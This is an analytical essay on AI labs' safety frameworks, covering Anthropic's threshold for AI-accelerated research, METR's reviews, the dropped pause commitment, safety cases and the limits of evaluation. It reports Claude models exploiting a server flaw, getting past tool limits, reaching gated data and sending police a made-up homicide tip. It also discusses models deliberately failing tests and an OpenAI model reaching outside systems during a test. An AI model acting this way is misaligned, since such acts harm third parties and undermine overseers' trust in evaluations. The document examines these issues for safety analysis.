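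Anthropic illustrates a doubling in the pace of progress with a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. If two such years of progress happened in one year, effective compute would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the rest:

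81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3³.

That is three years of algorithmic progress in one year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this would require of researchers, using a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

To triple the speed of algorithmic progress with the same computers, a company would need nine times as much labour. Doubling researchers' productivity would make algorithmic progress only about 1.4 (√2) times as fast, and overall progress about 20% faster. The April clarification therefore made a large difference to when Anthropic would reach the threshold.

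Cotra thinks labour may now need to speed up about tenfold, because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which is close. However, people are poor judges of their own speed-up. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

### Met by expectation

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations,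 leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

METR then looked at the period up to October. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, summarised its finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. METR thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

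On 9 November Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. Both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's rate of progress.

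Anthropic had good reason not to wait for proof, because by the time a test shows faster progress, the research behind that progress is already finished. In its October filing, Anthropic warned that it might notice an acceleration only afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

But outsiders can't check an expectation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Robot skill was a bad proxy for AI progress, but anyone at the fairground in Pomona could watch the robots and see when they fell.

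### The decision on pausing

Anthropic's 2023 policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic gave up that unilateral commitment in February 2026. It argued mainly that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also wrote that governments had acted slowly and that ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others to act. It feared that a company could not provide some of the later safeguards alone. RAND, for example, had judged its highest standard for protecting models against theft "currently not possible".

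The new policy still promises a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the AI-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic will match them. Anthropic says it may also pause in other situations but doesn't promise to. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

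The argument about competitors is plausible, but every company can make it, and if they all do, none of them will pause. OpenAI had already moved in this direction by April 2025, when Fortune reported that it might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's remaining promises may rarely apply, because leading companies are often only months apart and know little about each other's unreleased models. Anthropic itself expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether those promises apply.

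### Harm without the watched skill

Some people thought AI was safe as long as it had no robot body. Watching for self-replication could lead to a similar mistake if people assumed that a model had to copy itself to do serious harm. A model could instead sabotage the company that runs it or help an attacker. The comparison is only partly fair to Anthropic, which never claimed that self-replication was necessary for serious harm and had a separate threshold for biological weapons.

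Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, shows how much a model can do without a body. During tests and internal use, Claude had acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, in ways that nobody intended. The cases fell into four groups:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
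- submitting a sensitive form
- getting at data that required a fee or an access token
- getting round the limits on a tool for reading web pages.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model as recalling "someone matching the description in the area", although it had seen nobody. The police received the tip through a web form, so following Rodney Brooks's 2015 advice to keep the doors closed would not have stopped it.

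Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact, so they are weak evidence that Claude could cause a catastrophe. They do strongly suggest that it can affect people outside the laboratory without a body or copies of itself. Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, would not have reached a threshold for automating AI research.

### Watching one route out of three

A company can measure one danger accurately and still badly underestimate the total. Suppose an AI could cause some serious harm by three independent routes. The company watches one, which has a 1% chance of leading to the harm, and the two it doesn't watch have a 10% chance each. The chance that at least one of them leads to the harm is

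1 − (0.99 × 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.198, or about 20%.

| What the company does | Overall chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 19.8% |
| Blocks the watched route completely | 19.0% |
| Halves the chance on one unwatched route | 15.4% |
| Halves the chance on both unwatched routes | 10.7% |

A mediocre safeguard on one of the other routes reduces the total about five times as much as a perfect safeguard on the watched route, which reduces it by less than one percentage point.

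The routes may not be independent. If both unwatched routes depend on the same ability, so that both lead to harm or neither does, the total risk is about 11%, still far above the 1% from the route the company is watching.

Anthropic's 2026 framework covers more routes to harm than its first one did. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The last threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets, whether or not the systems could copy themselves.

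### Abilities that arrive in an unexpected order

People who measured AI progress by robots' motor skills expected dexterity to come before general AI, or at the same time. Safety frameworks also assume that capabilities arrive in a certain order, because a threshold works as a warning only if models reach it before they become dangerous.

AI may double the pace of research before it can replace researchers. In November 2026, Anthropic expected the pace to double, although Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its researchers. Anthropic's threshold counted either development, whereas a threshold for replacement alone would have given no warning.

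*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online essay, argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold would come too late. The threshold can be reached by making AI progress five times as fast for several months. OpenAI doesn't define "several", but seven months at that pace would produce 35 months of ordinary progress. The essay also objects that outsiders had assessed GPT-5.5 for the other dangers OpenAI tracks, but not for self-improvement.

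Forecasts can't reliably make up for a late threshold. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey conducted in late 2025, found that the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader noted that this was only five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three between them. Even so, the experts had expected that score to take about five years. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's November decision, which depends on forecasts, though these experts erred by underestimating progress.

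### Tasks that take people a long time

Chess and theorem proving became milestones for AI partly because people find them hard. Many tests of autonomy similarly rank tasks by how long they take a skilled person. One of Anthropic's early tests used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate, often 50%.

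The time a task takes people is a bad guide to its difficulty for AI across different kinds of work, as GPT-6 Astra's four hours with the pen and its holder showed. The comparison with robots is weaker within software, where tasks that take people longer have generally been harder for AI too. Human time is therefore a reasonable measure of AI's progress in software, but a poor basis for assuming that a model can't do something in another field.

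The essay on OpenAI's red line recommends halting development when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. This threshold would be clearer than "several months" of faster progress, but expensive to measure. Having one person do each of 50 two-month tasks once, to establish how long it takes, would require more than eight years of work. In a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

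### Tests that can't rule danger out

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish them. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI-research ability were saturated by August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

An easy test can reassure a company while its models fail it, but the company learns almost nothing from the test once they pass. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model could dangerously speed up AI research. A dangerous model would pass an easy coding test 99% of the time, and a harmless one would pass it 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, if the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 10.4%.

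Robots' clumsiness couldn't provide even this kind of reassurance. Failing a test rules out danger only if nearly every dangerous system would pass it, and a dangerous AI without a body would also fail to fold laundry.

Anthropic describes the result for biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials have been too slow to settle the question.

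Models could also fail a test on purpose, which is not a concern when a robot fails to fold a shirt. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model recognised its chemical and biological tests as tests, and whether it deliberately did badly. If, in the example above, a dangerous model would deliberately fail the test 5% of the time and a harmless one would always try its best, a failure would no longer be reassuring.

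### Where the comparison breaks down

Commentators used robots to judge how far away general AI was, whereas companies use thresholds to decide when to add safeguards. A threshold can therefore be useful even if it measures AI progress poorly. For example, although Anthropic never established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the biological threshold, the threshold led the company to build filters that it might otherwise have delayed. Anthropic counts this among the policy's successes.

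The same purpose makes a bad threshold more harmful. Someone wrongly reassured by a video of falling robots is only mistaken, but a company that wrongly concludes that its model is below a threshold may leave out a safeguard. Even when a model reaches the threshold and triggers a safeguard, the safeguard may not protect fully if it has gaps. Ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters that it hadn't noticed at the time.

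Companies also choose their own thresholds and have money at stake. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects that if a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find some way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He would still like them to honour thresholds when crossing them seems harmless, since that is what makes a commitment worth having. Anthropic's stated reasons for its revisions are mostly sensible, but a company isn't firmly bound by a commitment if it can always find a sensible reason to revise it.

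It is also unclear what Anthropic's November announcement will change. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". The company's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, detailed checks for misalignment, and central records of all critical AI development. AI would search those records for threats from people and AI systems.

### Alternatives to a single threshold

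A company that watches several indicators is less likely to miss a danger because one test is bad. METR used many kinds of evidence to judge Anthropic's acceleration, and the threshold can be met in two ways. But more indicators also produce more false alarms. If ten independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 40% chance of at least one. If the company waits until most of them agree, it may act too late. Similar indicators, such as ten coding tests, would also share the same blind spots.

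*Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google added "tracked" levels below its critical ones for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for misalignment. Anthropic's policy also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be worth adding. These would give companies time to prepare, but less of it as progress speeds up. A level that gives a year's warning at the usual pace gives six months if the pace doubles. Early levels also help only if AI systems reach them before becoming dangerous, so they too depend on an assumption about the order in which abilities appear.

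A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that the danger is low and can't simply point to the lack of a failed test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could occur. That claim is hard to support, and if it's wrong, the company may be watching the 1% route and missing the others.

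Developers also write their own safety cases. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. METR also found that a survey of Anthropic's staff was weak evidence. The review shows that companies can argue badly and that outside reviewers can catch the mistakes. Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the AI-research threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic must consult about changes to the policy, can request a review at other times, but that review may stay private.

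A company can slow its research as well as add safeguards to each model. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the pause came after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, and that OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its framework. OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the speed of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

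In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei runs Anthropic, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let a leading company shape the rules in its own favour. A law would at least address companies' unwillingness to pause alone, though it would not bind developers in other countries. It would also still need a good threshold for what counts as "much stronger". The wait would achieve little unless people used it to find and fix problems.

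Arvind Narayanan, who rejects Moravec's paradox as a way to predict AI, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that society shouldn't depend on predicting breakthroughs. New technology spreads slowly, which leaves time to adapt to what already exists. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and Narayanan complains that policymakers wasted most of that time when they could have worked out how to compensate drivers who would lose their jobs.

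The experts' record on laundry, theorems and programming supports Narayanan's doubts about prediction. Adaptation is a good response to harms that build up gradually, such as job losses, but a weaker one to the dangers these frameworks cover. An attacker needs only one copy of a model, whether or not most businesses have adopted it. Adoption also isn't slow in AI research, because the companies that build the models can use them in their own research before anyone else has access.
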